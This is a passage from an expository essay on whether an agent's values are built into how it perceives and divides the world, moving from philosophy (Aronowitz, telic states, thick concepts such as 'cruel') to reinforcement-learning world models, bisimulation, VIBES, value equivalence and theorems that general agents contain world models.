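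If valuing means only ranking things as better or worse, Masha's question about lunch does not show that she still values keeping the law. If valuing also includes treating some differences as more important than others, the question does show a remnant of her old values. Aronowitz contrasts this conclusion with Haas's view that the mind is constantly evaluating. Aronowitz holds that a description can contain values even when no evaluating is going on.

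Masha's categories pass the description test, since "meat", "dairy" and "after sunset" are neutral terms. They also pass the literal version of the change test, because they stayed the same when her values changed. But they fail the stricter version, which compares agents whose values used to differ, because a lifelong atheist with the same current rewards would probably not divide up lunch this way. Her case also suggests a problem with the swap test. She still plans well after replacing her explicit values, so by that test valuation is a separate part. But if Aronowitz is right, the swap left some of her old values in place.

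### States defined by a goal

Amir and colleagues present their theory as a formal account of the idea that values are embedded in state representations. They take inspiration from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group particular things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. Someone who wants a drink counts various objects as cups because they can all be used for drinking, whatever else they have in common.

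In the theory, an *experience* is a sequence of observations and actions. Each policy makes some experiences more likely than others, and so produces a probability distribution over them. A *goal* is a preference ordering of these distributions. If an agent considers two distributions equally good, they belong to the same *telic state*, from the Greek *telos*, meaning an end or purpose. (Reinforcement learning has a related idea, bisimulation, which merges situations that offer the same rewards now and later.)

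Suppose there are six routes from a person's home to a park. If they only want to reach the park, all six are equally good and form a single state. If they also want coffee on the way, and only two of the routes pass their favourite café, the six routes form two states. Always taking the first café route is then the same to them as always taking the second. Rolling a die to choose among all six is a different state, because it gives them only a one in three chance of coffee.

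Real agents cannot distinguish tiny differences in probability, so Amir and colleagues let an agent treat two distributions as equivalent when their chances of success differ by no more than some tolerance. This creates a small technical problem because the resulting groups overlap. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, a 50% chance of coffee is equivalent to 58%, and 58% is equivalent to 66%, but 50% is not equivalent to 66%. The goal therefore no longer determines where one state ends and the next begins, and the agent needs a further rule.

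Telic states fail the change test by definition, since wanting coffee splits one state into two. But the theory also relies on something that does not change with the goal. To work out how likely an experience is, the agent multiplies two kinds of probability at every step:

P(experience) = Π e(observation | past) × π(action | past).

The first factor, e, is the agent's model of the environment, and the second, π, is its policy. The model contains the fact that two of the routes pass the café, whether or not the person wants coffee. Without the model, the agent could not sort the routes by the new goal. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and set aside how it acquired one. They also take the sets of possible observations and actions as given, and accept that the structure of the physical world and what they call "sensorimotor primitives" constrain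 which states a goal can create.

So the theory is compatible with a lower layer of perception that does not depend on goals, and its account of the brain suggests there is one. Amir and colleagues expect two different hand movements towards the same button to be represented differently at the sensory and motor level, and similarly only at higher, more conceptual levels. A limited agent's model of the environment might also depend on its goals. For example, someone who never drank coffee might not have noticed the café. But the theory does not explain how this would happen, because it assumes the agent already has a model. For the same reason, it has no bearing on the learning test.

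Even the upper layer is easier to separate into parts than it looks. Suppose the person is giving up coffee and wants to avoid the café. This reverses the ordering, but distributions that were equally good before are still equally good, so the two states are unchanged. This holds for any goal and its opposite. An engineer could therefore reverse such an agent's preferences without changing its states, just as the food robot could switch to clearing poisonous mushrooms from a campsite. As with Masha's lunch, the grouping shows which differences matter to the agent but not which side it prefers.

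The telic theory and Aronowitz's argument both locate values in how an agent divides up possibilities, but they support different conclusions about where that division comes from. A telic state depends on the agent's current goal. If Masha's states were telic, she would have stopped asking "meat or dairy?" when she stopped caring about the rule, unless something in her new life gave her a reason to ask it. Telic states are closer to those of the maze robots, whose divisions can be derived from their goals, so by Aronowitz's criteria telic states would arguably only reflect values held elsewhere. But Amir and colleagues also allow states to influence goals. In the opening, a chess player may drop the goal of checkmate in favour of controlling the centre, because the player can actually plan to reach the states that go with the second goal.

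The description test gives a mixed result. The general definition of a telic state contains the evaluative phrase "equally good", but the states in the example can be described neutrally, as routes that pass the café and routes that do not. However, the theory allows a goal to be any ordering, so equally good experiences need not share a neutral feature. If they shared only their place in the ordering, the group could be described only by how good its members were. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether some ordinary moral words pick out groups of this kind.

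### Words such as "cruel"

Like "selfish", the words "cruel", "courageous" and "rude" seem both to describe and to evaluate. Philosophers call them *thick* terms, unlike "good" and "wrong", which do little more than evaluate. In 1981, John McDowell used such concepts, without calling them thick, to argue against non-cognitivism. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes such as disapproval rather than beliefs. McDowell understood this to mean that a person who calls an act cruel detects a feature that is there regardless of what anyone values, and adds a negative attitude to it.

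McDowell argued that if the feature and the attitude were separate, an outsider to a moral community could learn to detect the feature and then predict which new acts the community would call cruel, without trying to understand why its members object to cruelty. He thought this implausible for at least some moral concepts, because the outsider would not know how to extend the word to unfamiliar cases without understanding its evaluative point. If he is right, we cannot always find a neutral description, independent of the attitude, that covers exactly the right acts.

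R. M. Hare, a leading non-cognitivist, replied that a person who puts no value on kindness could still recognise kind people and predict whom others would call kind. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, thinks Hare misses the point. McDowell required the outsider only to try to make sense of the community's values, not to share them, and Hare assumes that kind people have some neutral quality in common. But Blomberg also finds McDowell's argument weak. It depends on an intuition about an imaginary outsider, and its defenders have not clearly explained how grasping an evaluative point differs from accepting it.

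Elstein and Hurka (2009) give a stronger reply in *From thick to thin*, accepting McDowell's main premise that nobody can apply the important thick terms without making evaluations. They argue that we can still analyse these terms into a description and simple evaluations such as "good" and "bad". In some cases, the description gives only the general type of feature that matters. Calling a distribution "just", for example, means calling it good because of something about its pattern, without specifying whether the pattern is equality or reward according to merit. An egalitarian and a believer in merit can therefore share the concept while disagreeing about which distributions are just.

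In other cases, the description itself contains a second evaluation. Courage involves accepting harm to oneself for the sake of a good that outweighs it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation was worth more than the harm, whereas risking death to keep a nickel from a robber is foolhardy. Calling an act courageous therefore requires a view about which goals are good.

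Cruelty works in a similar way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to defining a cruel act as one that causes deep suffering. Surgeons before anaesthetics caused great pain but were not usually cruel, while someone who corrupts a talented young person to ruin their future is cruel even if the victim never suffers obvious pain. Elstein and Hurka answer that cruelty means causing something bad because one wants it or is indifferent to it. On their account, the surgeons were not usually cruel because of their motives, and the corrupter is cruel because wasting a great talent counts as something bad.

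This analysis separates evaluation from description, but it does not pass the description test, because it still contains the word "bad". It comes closer to passing the swap test, because one theory of what is bad can replace another while the neutral parts, about causes and motives, stay the same. Whether it passes the change test depends on what counts as perception. Suppose someone chooses 10 units of happiness for themselves over 11 for other people. On Elstein and Hurka's account, a strict impartialist will call this selfish, but someone who thinks people may give their own happiness a little extra weight will not, although they would object to choosing 10 over 1,000. A person who moves from the first view to the second will classify the act differently, but can see the same two amounts of happiness as clearly as before.

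Philosophers who think that thick concepts cannot be analysed like this need a stronger claim than McDowell's premise. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that the disentangling argument does not succeed against reductive views in general, and that McDowell's remarks were about evaluation as a whole, so they apply to "good" as well as "cruel". Roberts argues that anyone defending irreducible thick concepts must hold that they are *shapeless*, meaning that no neutral feature unites everything they apply to. The lack of a neutral phrase that means the same as "cruel" does not establish shapelessness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but pick out the same stuff, and investigation might similarly discover a neutral feature that all cruel acts share.

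Nobody has found such a feature, which is some evidence for shapelessness. Against it, Blomberg reports Simon Blackburn's argument that a word is easier to teach and learn if the things it applies to have something neutral in common. Blackburn expects most thick words to be like this, including "cruel", but allows exceptions such as "funny" and "gross". Jonathan Dancy replies that neural network models of the mind suggest a learner could master a category that has no single unifying feature.

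If "cruel" is shapeless, it would fail the description test only as a category. Roberts notes that philosophers commonly accept that two things cannot differ in value without differing in some other way. On that assumption, a complete neutral description of a particular act would include everything that makes it cruel, but would not show which other acts belong in the same category. An agent with no values could therefore perceive each act in full detail and still not know how to sort them.

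Even then, the agent might be able to sort acts as the community does without sharing its values. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", held that an observer who imaginatively grasps the point of such a word can predict how people will use it without sharing their values. Masha could presumably still say which meals her old community would forbid. McDowell's argument is therefore compatible with an agent passing the change test, because the agent may give up a value and keep the category as long as it still understands the evaluation it no longer makes. Whether an agent could pass the learning test remains open, because one that had never valued anything might be unable to acquire that understanding.

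All of this assumes that the evaluation is part of what a thick word means. On a rival view, it belongs to how people use the word. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, people who reject the sexual morality behind "chaste" avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, but are also reluctant to say that she isn't or to ask whether she is. If approval were part of what "Isolde is chaste" asserts, it is hard to see why they would mind denying it. But calling an act cruel and "not bad in any way for it" sounds contradictory, which is evidence that the evaluation is part of the meaning.

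If the rival view is right, "chaste" might just mean showing a certain kind of sexual restraint, and what it describes would pass the description test. But a category can reflect values even when it is described in neutral words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a manager who asks a language model which applicant is "most qualified". The answer can look like a plain description but conceal a judgement about what matters in the job. The people who will not ask whether Isolde is chaste may be objecting to a judgement of this kind. They could answer the question in neutral words, but they do not think people should be sorted in that way.

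## What artificial agents represent when trained on a single reward

Masha's categories came from her upbringing, and the maze robots' came from a designer. A learning agent has to form its own state representation during training, and what the representation keeps depends on what it is trained to predict. Engineers can train it to predict everything the agent observes, or only what is relevant to reward. Training it to predict everything could let the agent take on a new job with the perception it already has, but this requires a larger representation.

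### Learning to predict everything

Dreamer, a widely used reinforcement learning system, mostly follows the first approach. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes its three neural networks, which learn at the same time. The world model turns each image into a compact code and predicts how the code will change after each action. The critic, a learned value function, estimates future reward from the code, and the actor chooses actions. The actor and critic learn mainly from sequences of codes that the world model generates. To keep the code informative, the world model must also learn to reconstruct the whole image from it, including the parts that don't affect reward.

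Dreamer matched or beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Because the code also has to predict reward, Hafner and colleagues tested which training signal mattered more. They stopped reward and value predictions from shaping the code in one version, and image reconstruction from shaping it in another. Performance across 14 tasks depended mainly on reconstruction. This is good evidence that perception can pass the learning test, although Dreamer's actor still pursued reward and so influenced which images the world model learned from.

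Keller and colleagues removed that influence by using curiosity and similar drives to select the experience. A new agent that started with their best model for Craftax scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice with the task's reward, compared with 5.9 for one that started from scratch.

Reward can still help shape the code. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a version of Dreamer that predicts its own future codes instead of reconstructing images. On Crafter, the game that Craftax reimplements, it scored 16.2%, about the same as Dreamer's 14.5%. The score fell to 12.7% when reward prediction could no longer shape the code, and to 3.2% without training to predict future codes.

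### Better predictions, worse actions

An imperfect model that is scored on everything it predicts can get better at prediction while getting worse at earning reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) use the term *objective mismatch* for the gap between training a model to predict well and using it to earn reward. Suppose a food robot's model predicts a hundred details of what the camera will show once the robot turns a mushroom over. A model that gets 99 details right but misjudges the gills scores better than one that gets 90 right including the gills, even though only the second is useful for gathering food.

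Lambert and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in a model for balancing a pole on a moving cart. They searched for small changes to the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making its predictions worse. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while accuracy on test data slightly improved. The original and altered models led to similar plans except at one moment, when a small error changed the outcome.

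Ordinary training can also produce a mismatch. Lambert and colleagues compared 1,000 models of the cart and 2,400 models of a simulated running robot. Accuracy on data from expert runs was somewhat correlated with reward, but accuracy across the whole range of possible situations was not clearly correlated with it. They got better results from small datasets by giving more weight to errors near the best route through the task, which requires knowing that route in advance.

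The separation principle avoids the problem by assuming a correct model of how the system moves. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, point out that a model that is accurate everywhere is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that no agent with finite capacity can have one. Planning can also make a model's errors more harmful. Because a planner looks for actions with high predicted reward, it tends to find those whose reward the model overestimates. Yu and colleagues see the same mismatch between accuracy and usefulness in recent video-generating models, whose developers sometimes treat realistic pictures as evidence that a model will help a robot make decisions.

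### When two situations count as the same

An agent can save capacity by treating two situations as the same whenever the difference between them cannot affect reward. *Bisimulation* makes this idea exact. Here a situation is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A way of grouping situations is a bisimulation if, for any two situations in the same group, every action has

- the same chance of bringing each possible reward, and
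- the same chance of leading to each group.

The definition is recursive because it uses the groups to determine which situations belong together. Two situations in the same group can lead to completely different images, as long as those images also share a group.

The food robot in the first wood can face six situations, because a mushroom is red or brown and the robot either hasn't seen its gills, has seen that it is edible, or has seen that it is poisonous. Ignoring colour leaves three groups. Within each group, the rewards are the same for both colours. Picking an unseen mushroom brings +1 or −1 with equal probability, and once the robot has seen the gills, the reward for picking depends only on them. The chances of reaching each group don't depend on colour either. Turning over an unseen mushroom leads to "edible" or "poisonous" with equal probability, and picking it or moving on leads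 to a new unseen mushroom. The robot can therefore ignore colour, but it can't merge the groups any further, because picking has different consequences in each.

Keeping all six situations separate is also a bisimulation, since each situation matches itself. Engineers usually want the coarsest grouping, which has the fewest distinctions but still allows the best possible behaviour.

| Robot | Wood | Coarsest groups |
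|---|---|---|
| Food | First (colour does not predict edibility) | Unseen; edible; poisonous |
| Campsite (rewards reversed) | First | Unseen; edible; poisonous |
| Pigment | First | Red; brown |
| Food | Second (brown is more often edible) | Unseen red; unseen brown; edible; poisonous |

In the second wood, the food robot needs to know a mushroom's colour until it has seen the gills. The coarsest grouping therefore depends on how the world works as well as on the reward. A robot that uses this grouping gets the same results as the earlier food robot that had room for only one distinction. It fails the change test but passes the description test, and it also passes the swap test when the reward is only reversed.

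Bisimulation also keeps some distinctions that a sensible robot would never use. If eating one poisonous mushroom gave a reward of −1 and eating another gave −9, bisimulation would put them in different groups, even though the robot should leave both alone.

### A representation built for one reward

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, built VIBES, a system that approximates such groupings from images. They give the example of a self-driving car, which needs to represent traffic lights but not the leaves on nearby trees. A model that must reconstruct the image has to devote capacity to both.

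VIBES replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with a contest between two predictors of the next code. The world model predicts it from the current code and action, while an *adversary* network predicts it from the full history of images and actions. Training maximises the average of

log p(reward | code, action) + log p(next code | code, action) − log p_adv(next code | full history).

The reward term pushes the code to include whatever predicts reward. The other two terms compare the world model with the adversary. If the code lacks something useful, the adversary predicts better, and the difference lowers the score. Suppose a code in the second wood leaves out the colour of unseen mushrooms. The world model can only give each one a 60% chance of being edible. The adversary has the image, so it gives brown mushrooms 80% and red ones 40%, and predicts better by about 0.12 bits per mushroom.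 Adding colour to the code removes this difference.

In the first wood, an agent can score equally well whether or not its code includes colour, because the score does not penalise extra information. Freed and colleagues point out that a code that preserved the entire history would also be sufficient. The pressure to discard irrelevant detail comes from limited capacity, as in rate-distortion theory. The VIBES code is a list of 50 numbers with a fixed overall length and some added noise, so it can carry only a limited amount of information. With enough capacity, an agent trained on a single reward might keep representing things that are irrelevant to that reward.

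Freed and colleagues tested VIBES on six tasks with simulated bodies while videos played in the background, the bodies changed colour and the camera moved.

| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| VIBES design, trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
| DreamerV3 (the 12-million-parameter version) | 277 |

The reconstructing version has the same architecture as VIBES, so most of the gap between 417 and 701 probably comes from the training objective. But reconstruction made little difference on a running task, and the reconstructing version scored slightly higher on a walking one.

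VIBES made one of its clearest gains on a task in which an arm had to reach a randomly placed target, scoring 930 while no rival averaged more than 600. Freed and colleagues suggest that many methods concentrate on whatever the agent's actions affect. The arm cannot move the target, so those methods represent it poorly, even though it determines the reward. The VIBES codes also grouped scenes that differed only by a rotation of the arm and target around the centre. An exact physical description would distinguish these scenes, but the arm should move the same way in each.

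VIBES and DreamerV3 were closer when a robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of a still image of a room. VIBES scored 562 on the cube and 757 on the tap, and DreamerV3 scored 607 and 851, but the differences were not statistically significant. VIBES had about a third as many parameters and trained for about half as many steps. A smaller DreamerV3, with 0.7 million parameters, scored only 435 and 105. When the background doesn't move, a large enough model can apparently represent it and still do the task.

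To see what the codes contained, Freed and colleagues took images from the cube task and, for each one, found the five other images with the most similar codes. For DreamerV3, 41% of these came from the same room as the original image, compared with 8% for VIBES. Chance would give about 1%, so the VIBES codes still contained some information about the room.

Changing the reward in VIBES means training the representation again, which Freed and colleagues list as a limitation. VIBES therefore fails the change test, and it should pass the swap test only for new rewards that depend on distinctions its representation has kept.

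*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids the retraining by giving the encoder a written description of the task along with the image, so the same image produces different codes for different tasks. With eight moving decoys that resembled the target, the system kept an average of 84% of the success rate it had without decoys, compared with 42% for other systems. Its perception also fails the change test, but it can change immediately. The researchers paired each cluttered image with a copy that had no decoys, so the encoder learned what to ignore from their judgement of what was relevant, rather than from reward as in VIBES.

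### Ignoring detail without a reward

*Joint-embedding* world models predict the code of the next image without reconstructing the image itself, so they don't need to represent every leaf in a scene. But a background that hardly changes is easy to predict, so a code can score well by representing the background and little else. Researchers call details that change this little "slow features".

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tried to filter them out using the dynamics of the task. They started from a standard measure of how much two situations differ for an agent with a given policy:

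difference = gap in expected reward + γ × gap between the distributions of what comes next,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. They then dropped the reward term, so that their model would not depend on any one task. In a separate analysis of a maze task, they added a reward predictor. Its error fell almost to zero early in training, and they concluded that reward had a negligible influence on the code. This may not hold for harder tasks, where reward could depend on something that the dynamics alone would not single out.

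Toso and colleagues compared their model with DINO-WM, an existing joint-embedding model. In the maze, DINO-WM reached its goal in 80% of trials with the familiar background, but new backgrounds reduced that rate by a relative 10% to 40%. The new model's success rate started at 78% and never fell by more than 3%. On a block-pushing task with little training data, changes to the scene reduced DINO-WM's success rate by an average of 48% and the new model's by 8%. In the original scene, however, the new model succeeded in only 36% of trials, compared with 48% for DINO-WM.

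Dynamics alone could not have produced this result. Without the reward condition, a robot could put every situation into one group and still have a bisimulation, because every action would lead to that group with certainty. In the wood, that robot would not distinguish edible mushrooms from poisonous ones or red from brown. Toso and colleagues prevented this collapse by requiring the codes to vary. The ordinary form of that requirement still preserved the background, so they exempted the direction in which the codes varied most, which they had found mostly reflected the background. They also used visual features from a network trained on a large collection of images, and the average loss rose to 29% when they trained the visual encoder from scratch instead. Their model passes the learning test for reward, but reward alone was not enough to teach it what to keep.

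Other systems use the agent's actions to select what to represent. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what the agent can control from what it cannot, and assumes that visual distractions are uncontrollable. *TaskSense* (2026) directs attention to the parts of an image that help predict the agent's actions, but notes that these may differ from the parts that matter for long-term reward. For example, a food robot can't make a poisonous mushroom edible, so a filter that kept only what the robot controls would discard the mushroom's edibility, which the robot needs to know.

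### A model of the world inside a value function

Some agents have no separate world model. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained such an agent to play Crafter, a game in which a player gathers resources, makes tools and eventually mines a diamond. The agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements in a game, and gained or lost 0.1 with each change in health. Its critic produced a single number, and training never required it to predict what would happen next.

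Naderi and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by editing recorded situations one detail at a time and comparing its estimates. A player needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. If the critic had learned only that diamonds are associated with reward, a diamond would raise its estimate whether or not the player had the pickaxe. If it had learned that the pickaxe is needed, its estimate should be highest when the diamond and the pickaxe were both present.

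| What the critic should have learned | Situations tested | Estimates in the expected order |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond requires an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron requires a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A plant must be ripe to eat | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Nearby water matters most to a thirsty player in poor health | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Nearby food matters most to a hungry player in poor health | 9,692 | 83.2% |

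Random estimates would be in the expected order about 25% of the time for diamonds and iron, and 50% for plants. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. The results do show that the critic combines facts about the game according to the game's rules, so something like perception can develop inside an evaluator. They also show that reward can be enough to teach such distinctions, though not that it is necessary.

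"World model" may be too strong a term for this result. The diamond test used situations where the player already faced the diamond and was about to collect it, so a critic could pass by learning which combinations come just before a reward, without predicting anything further ahead. The critic also estimates reward for the agent's usual way of playing, so an engineer could not use it directly to predict what a particular action would lead to. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the agent received a list of symbols for each scene, so it did not have to recognise objects in an image.

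The critic's single number also mixes different kinds of information. The agent has no memory, and the critic seems to use the player's possessions to estimate how many achievements remain. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the possessions between an early and a late scene in each of 10,000 games, the later possessions lowered the critic's value in both scenes 89% of the time. A pickaxe can therefore raise the value because it makes a diamond obtainable, or lower it because it suggests that the player has already collected most of the rewards. Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, but the critic typically gave a scene with stone a lower value when the player had that pickaxe.

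This agent also walked into lava in 69% of games, which resulted from its reward, although it looked like a failure of perception. Walking into lava ended the game without a penalty. Just before the agent did this, its food, water or energy was almost always low, and the critic's estimate was below zero in 72% of cases. Later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones, so losing a point of health and regaining it ten steps later has a net value of about −0.01. Once few achievements remained, ending the game could therefore be worth more than continuing. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often.

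An engineer can discard Dreamer's critic and still have a model that predicts the results of actions. It is less clear what the Crafter critic would retain if its reward changed. The network's features might be reusable, but Naderi and colleagues did not test this, because they trained the agent with the death penalty from scratch.

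## Why agents with many goals need a model that favours none of them

The Crafter agent had only one reward, so nothing in its training pushed it to learn facts that would matter only under a different one. Bisimulation and VIBES are designed to leave such facts out. An agent with a second goal can ignore less. If the food robot also has to gather pigment, for example, its world model has to be right about colour as well as edibility. Several formal results on what happens as the number of goals grows support the idea that a sufficiently versatile agent's world model passes the change test, but they are much weaker evidence that such an agent passes the swap test.

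### Models that agree about value

An agent can work out how good a situation is one step at a time, by adding the reward for its next action to the value of wherever that action leads. This calculation is a *Bellman update*. Take a policy π and any function v that gives each situation a number. The update for situation s is

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)],

where a is the action that the policy chooses, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Repeating the update eventually produces the policy's true value function, whatever v the agent started with. An agent that plans with a world model uses the model's predictions of r and s′ in place of the real ones.

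In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. An agent that plans only with those policies and functions can use either model, even if one is badly wrong about everything else.

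Suppose the food robot's camera shows both cap and gills, and it is about to move on to the next mushroom. Moving on earns no reward, and γ is 0.9. Let v be 1 for an edible mushroom and 0 for a poisonous one, which the robot would leave alone. In the first wood half the mushrooms are edible, so the update is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A model in which every mushroom is brown gives the same update, as long as half of them are edible. The pigment job adds a second function, equal to 1 for red and 0 for brown, which rules out the all-brown model.

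| Model of the next mushroom | Update for food | Update for pigment | Update for "red and edible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model (four kinds, equally common) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| All brown, half of them edible | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Half red and edible, half brown and poisonous | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The model in the bottom row has the right number of edible mushrooms and the right number of red ones, but it wrongly makes colour a perfect guide to edibility. Neither job exposes this mistake, but a third would, such as gathering for a cook who wants only mushrooms that are both red and edible. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so three numbers are enough to specify them, and each of the three jobs determines one of those numbers.

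Adding the job of clearing poisonous mushrooms from the campsite would not have narrowed the set of acceptable models, because its function is 1 minus the food function. Grimm and colleagues prove that a weighted sum of functions already in use never narrows the set. With enough independent functions, and policies that together cover every action in every state, only the true model remains. The true model is also acceptable for every smaller set of jobs, so an agent that has it can change jobs without changing its model.

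This assumes that the agent can represent the true model. If it can't, adding jobs eventually leaves no model that is acceptable for all of them, and the agent has to tolerate errors on some. The robot with the one-bit signal was in a similar position, since its signal could serve the food job or the pigment job but not both.

Considering more ways of doing one job has a different effect from adding jobs. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires a model to match only the value functions of actual policies, all under a single reward. Several models generally meet this requirement even when every possible policy is included, and planning with any of them gives the best policy for that reward. A model can be completely wrong about a feature, such as the background of an image, if it affects none of the values. Colour is such a feature for the food robot if every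 policy under consideration ignores it.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Many agents have no explicit world model to inspect. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent must still have learned one if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. The proof applies however the agent was designed or trained.

It assumes an environment with a finite number of situations, in which the agent can get from any situation to any other and the probabilities of moving between them under each action never change. The agent always sees which situation it is in, receives a goal as input, and responds with a definite action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth*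 n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the *failure rate*.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one situation leads to a certain other situation. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

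|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and an agent that never falls short (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and at most 0.05 when n = 201. Even for an agent with only a quarter of the best possible success rate, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 201. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P = 0.001, n = 51 and δ = 0, it is about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about such events.

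The observer gets this information by setting either-or goals. In the second wood, where 80% of brown mushrooms are edible, the observer might ask the robot to raise an arm and then turn over 25 brown mushrooms. The robot succeeds if it raises its left arm and finds more than k edible ones, or if it raises its right arm and finds k or fewer. Nothing the robot does affects how many are edible, so it can only pick the likelier option, and the arm it raises shows which one it picked.

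With k = 19, the left-arm option has a 62% chance of success, so a perfect robot raises its left arm. With k = 20, the chance falls to 42%, so it switches to its right arm. The switch at 20 out of 25 gives an estimate of 0.8. This goal has a depth of 51, because each mushroom adds two subgoals and raising an arm adds one. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch anywhere from k = 19 to k = 21, giving an estimate between 0.76 and 0.84.

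In Jeffrey's theory, an observer who knows only what an agent prefers may be unable to tell its beliefs from its values. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because their observer sets the agent's goals and so already knows them.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Suppose the robot's goal is to see edible gills at the very next step. If turning over the mushroom is the only way to do that, the robot will turn it over whether the chance of success is 80% or 8%. Its best policy depends on which action is most likely to work, and many different sets of probabilities rank the actions the same way. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down the probabilities from such an agent's choices. An agent's choices can reveal the probabilities only if its goal makes it compare what will happen over many steps.

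Real agents rarely meet the theorem's requirement, since they may be good at most goals and very bad at a few. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error of the recovered models still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the formula suggests.

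### Randomised agents and hidden situations

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent that sometimes acts at random must still learn a model if its failure rate is below one half. At one half or above, it can answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and so reveal nothing. Randomness does weaken the guarantee. For P = 0.5, n = 51 and no failures, the error bound is about 0.18, compared with 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

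Cifuentes also found simpler goals that reveal the same information. The 25-mushroom goal can be met by a huge number of sequences, because the edible mushrooms can come in any order. With the simpler goals, the observer offers the robot a choice between finding several edible mushrooms in a row and finding a poisonous one at the first attempt. If P = 0.8, the chance of seven edible mushrooms in a row is 21%, the chance of eight is 17%, and the chance of a poisonous one at the first attempt is 20%. A perfect robot therefore chooses the run of seven over the poisonous mushroom, but not the run of eight. The observer can tell from these two choices alone that P lies between about 0.80 and 0.81.

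The extension to partial observation seems more relevant to perception. Cifuentes proves that the result for randomised agents also holds when the agent's observations are incomplete, even if every situation looks the same to it. The goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by making the right first choice and then wandering at random. It needs to know the probabilities to make that choice, but it never needs to know where it is. It can even achieve a goal without noticing, because the goals refer to real situations rather than to its observations.

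If the goals were about observations instead, an agent that observed the same thing everywhere would not need to know the probabilities. The extension therefore shows that a versatile agent must know how its world works, but not that it must be able to recognise its own situation.

### Whether the recovered model is a separate part

Richens and colleagues note that the theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else. A designer who knows the second wood perfectly could write out an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history of events. A robot that follows the table meets the theorem's conditions, and an observer could recover the 0.8 from its choices, even though no part of the robot models mushrooms or evaluates them. No single entry in the table contains the 0.8, which can be found only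 by comparing the entries for k = 19 and k = 20.

The table robot can still change goals, but that isn't enough to pass the swap test, because the theorem defines an agent as something that takes goals as input. If an engineer wanted the robot to pursue a goal missing from the table, there would be no perceptual part to connect to the new goal.

No real agent could store such a table. Cifuentes points out that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a network that handles many of them must reuse what it has learned. A shared model of the world, with the goal as a separate input, may well be the most efficient way to do that. This is a plausible argument for separate parts, but it depends on how networks learn and store information, which the theorem does not cover.

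An engineer could also create the separation afterwards by asking a table robot enough either-or questions, writing down the recovered probabilities, and then using them to plan under any reward. Richens and colleagues suggest recovering models this way to help people check the plans of agents they don't otherwise understand. This could be laborious, since even an environment with 20 situations and 5 actions has up to 2,000 probabilities to estimate.

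The theorem is better evidence on the change test. If two agents in the same environment both meet its conditions, their policies must encode nearly the same probabilities for common events, whatever rewards shaped their training. But the theorem takes the list of situations as given. Aronowitz, like Amir and colleagues, locates values in how an agent divides the world into situations, and two agents that agreed on every probability could still have learned to divide it differently.

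### Fitness and truth in evolution

Psychologists have a similar dispute about animals, with reproductive fitness in place of reward. In *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue that natural selection favours perceptions that guide useful behaviour over accurate ones. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where an icon lets someone open a file without showing the circuits that store it. Male jewel beetles, for example, look for females by their glossy, dimpled, brown wing cases. When people threw away beer bottles that looked similar, the males swarmed over the bottles and ignored the females.

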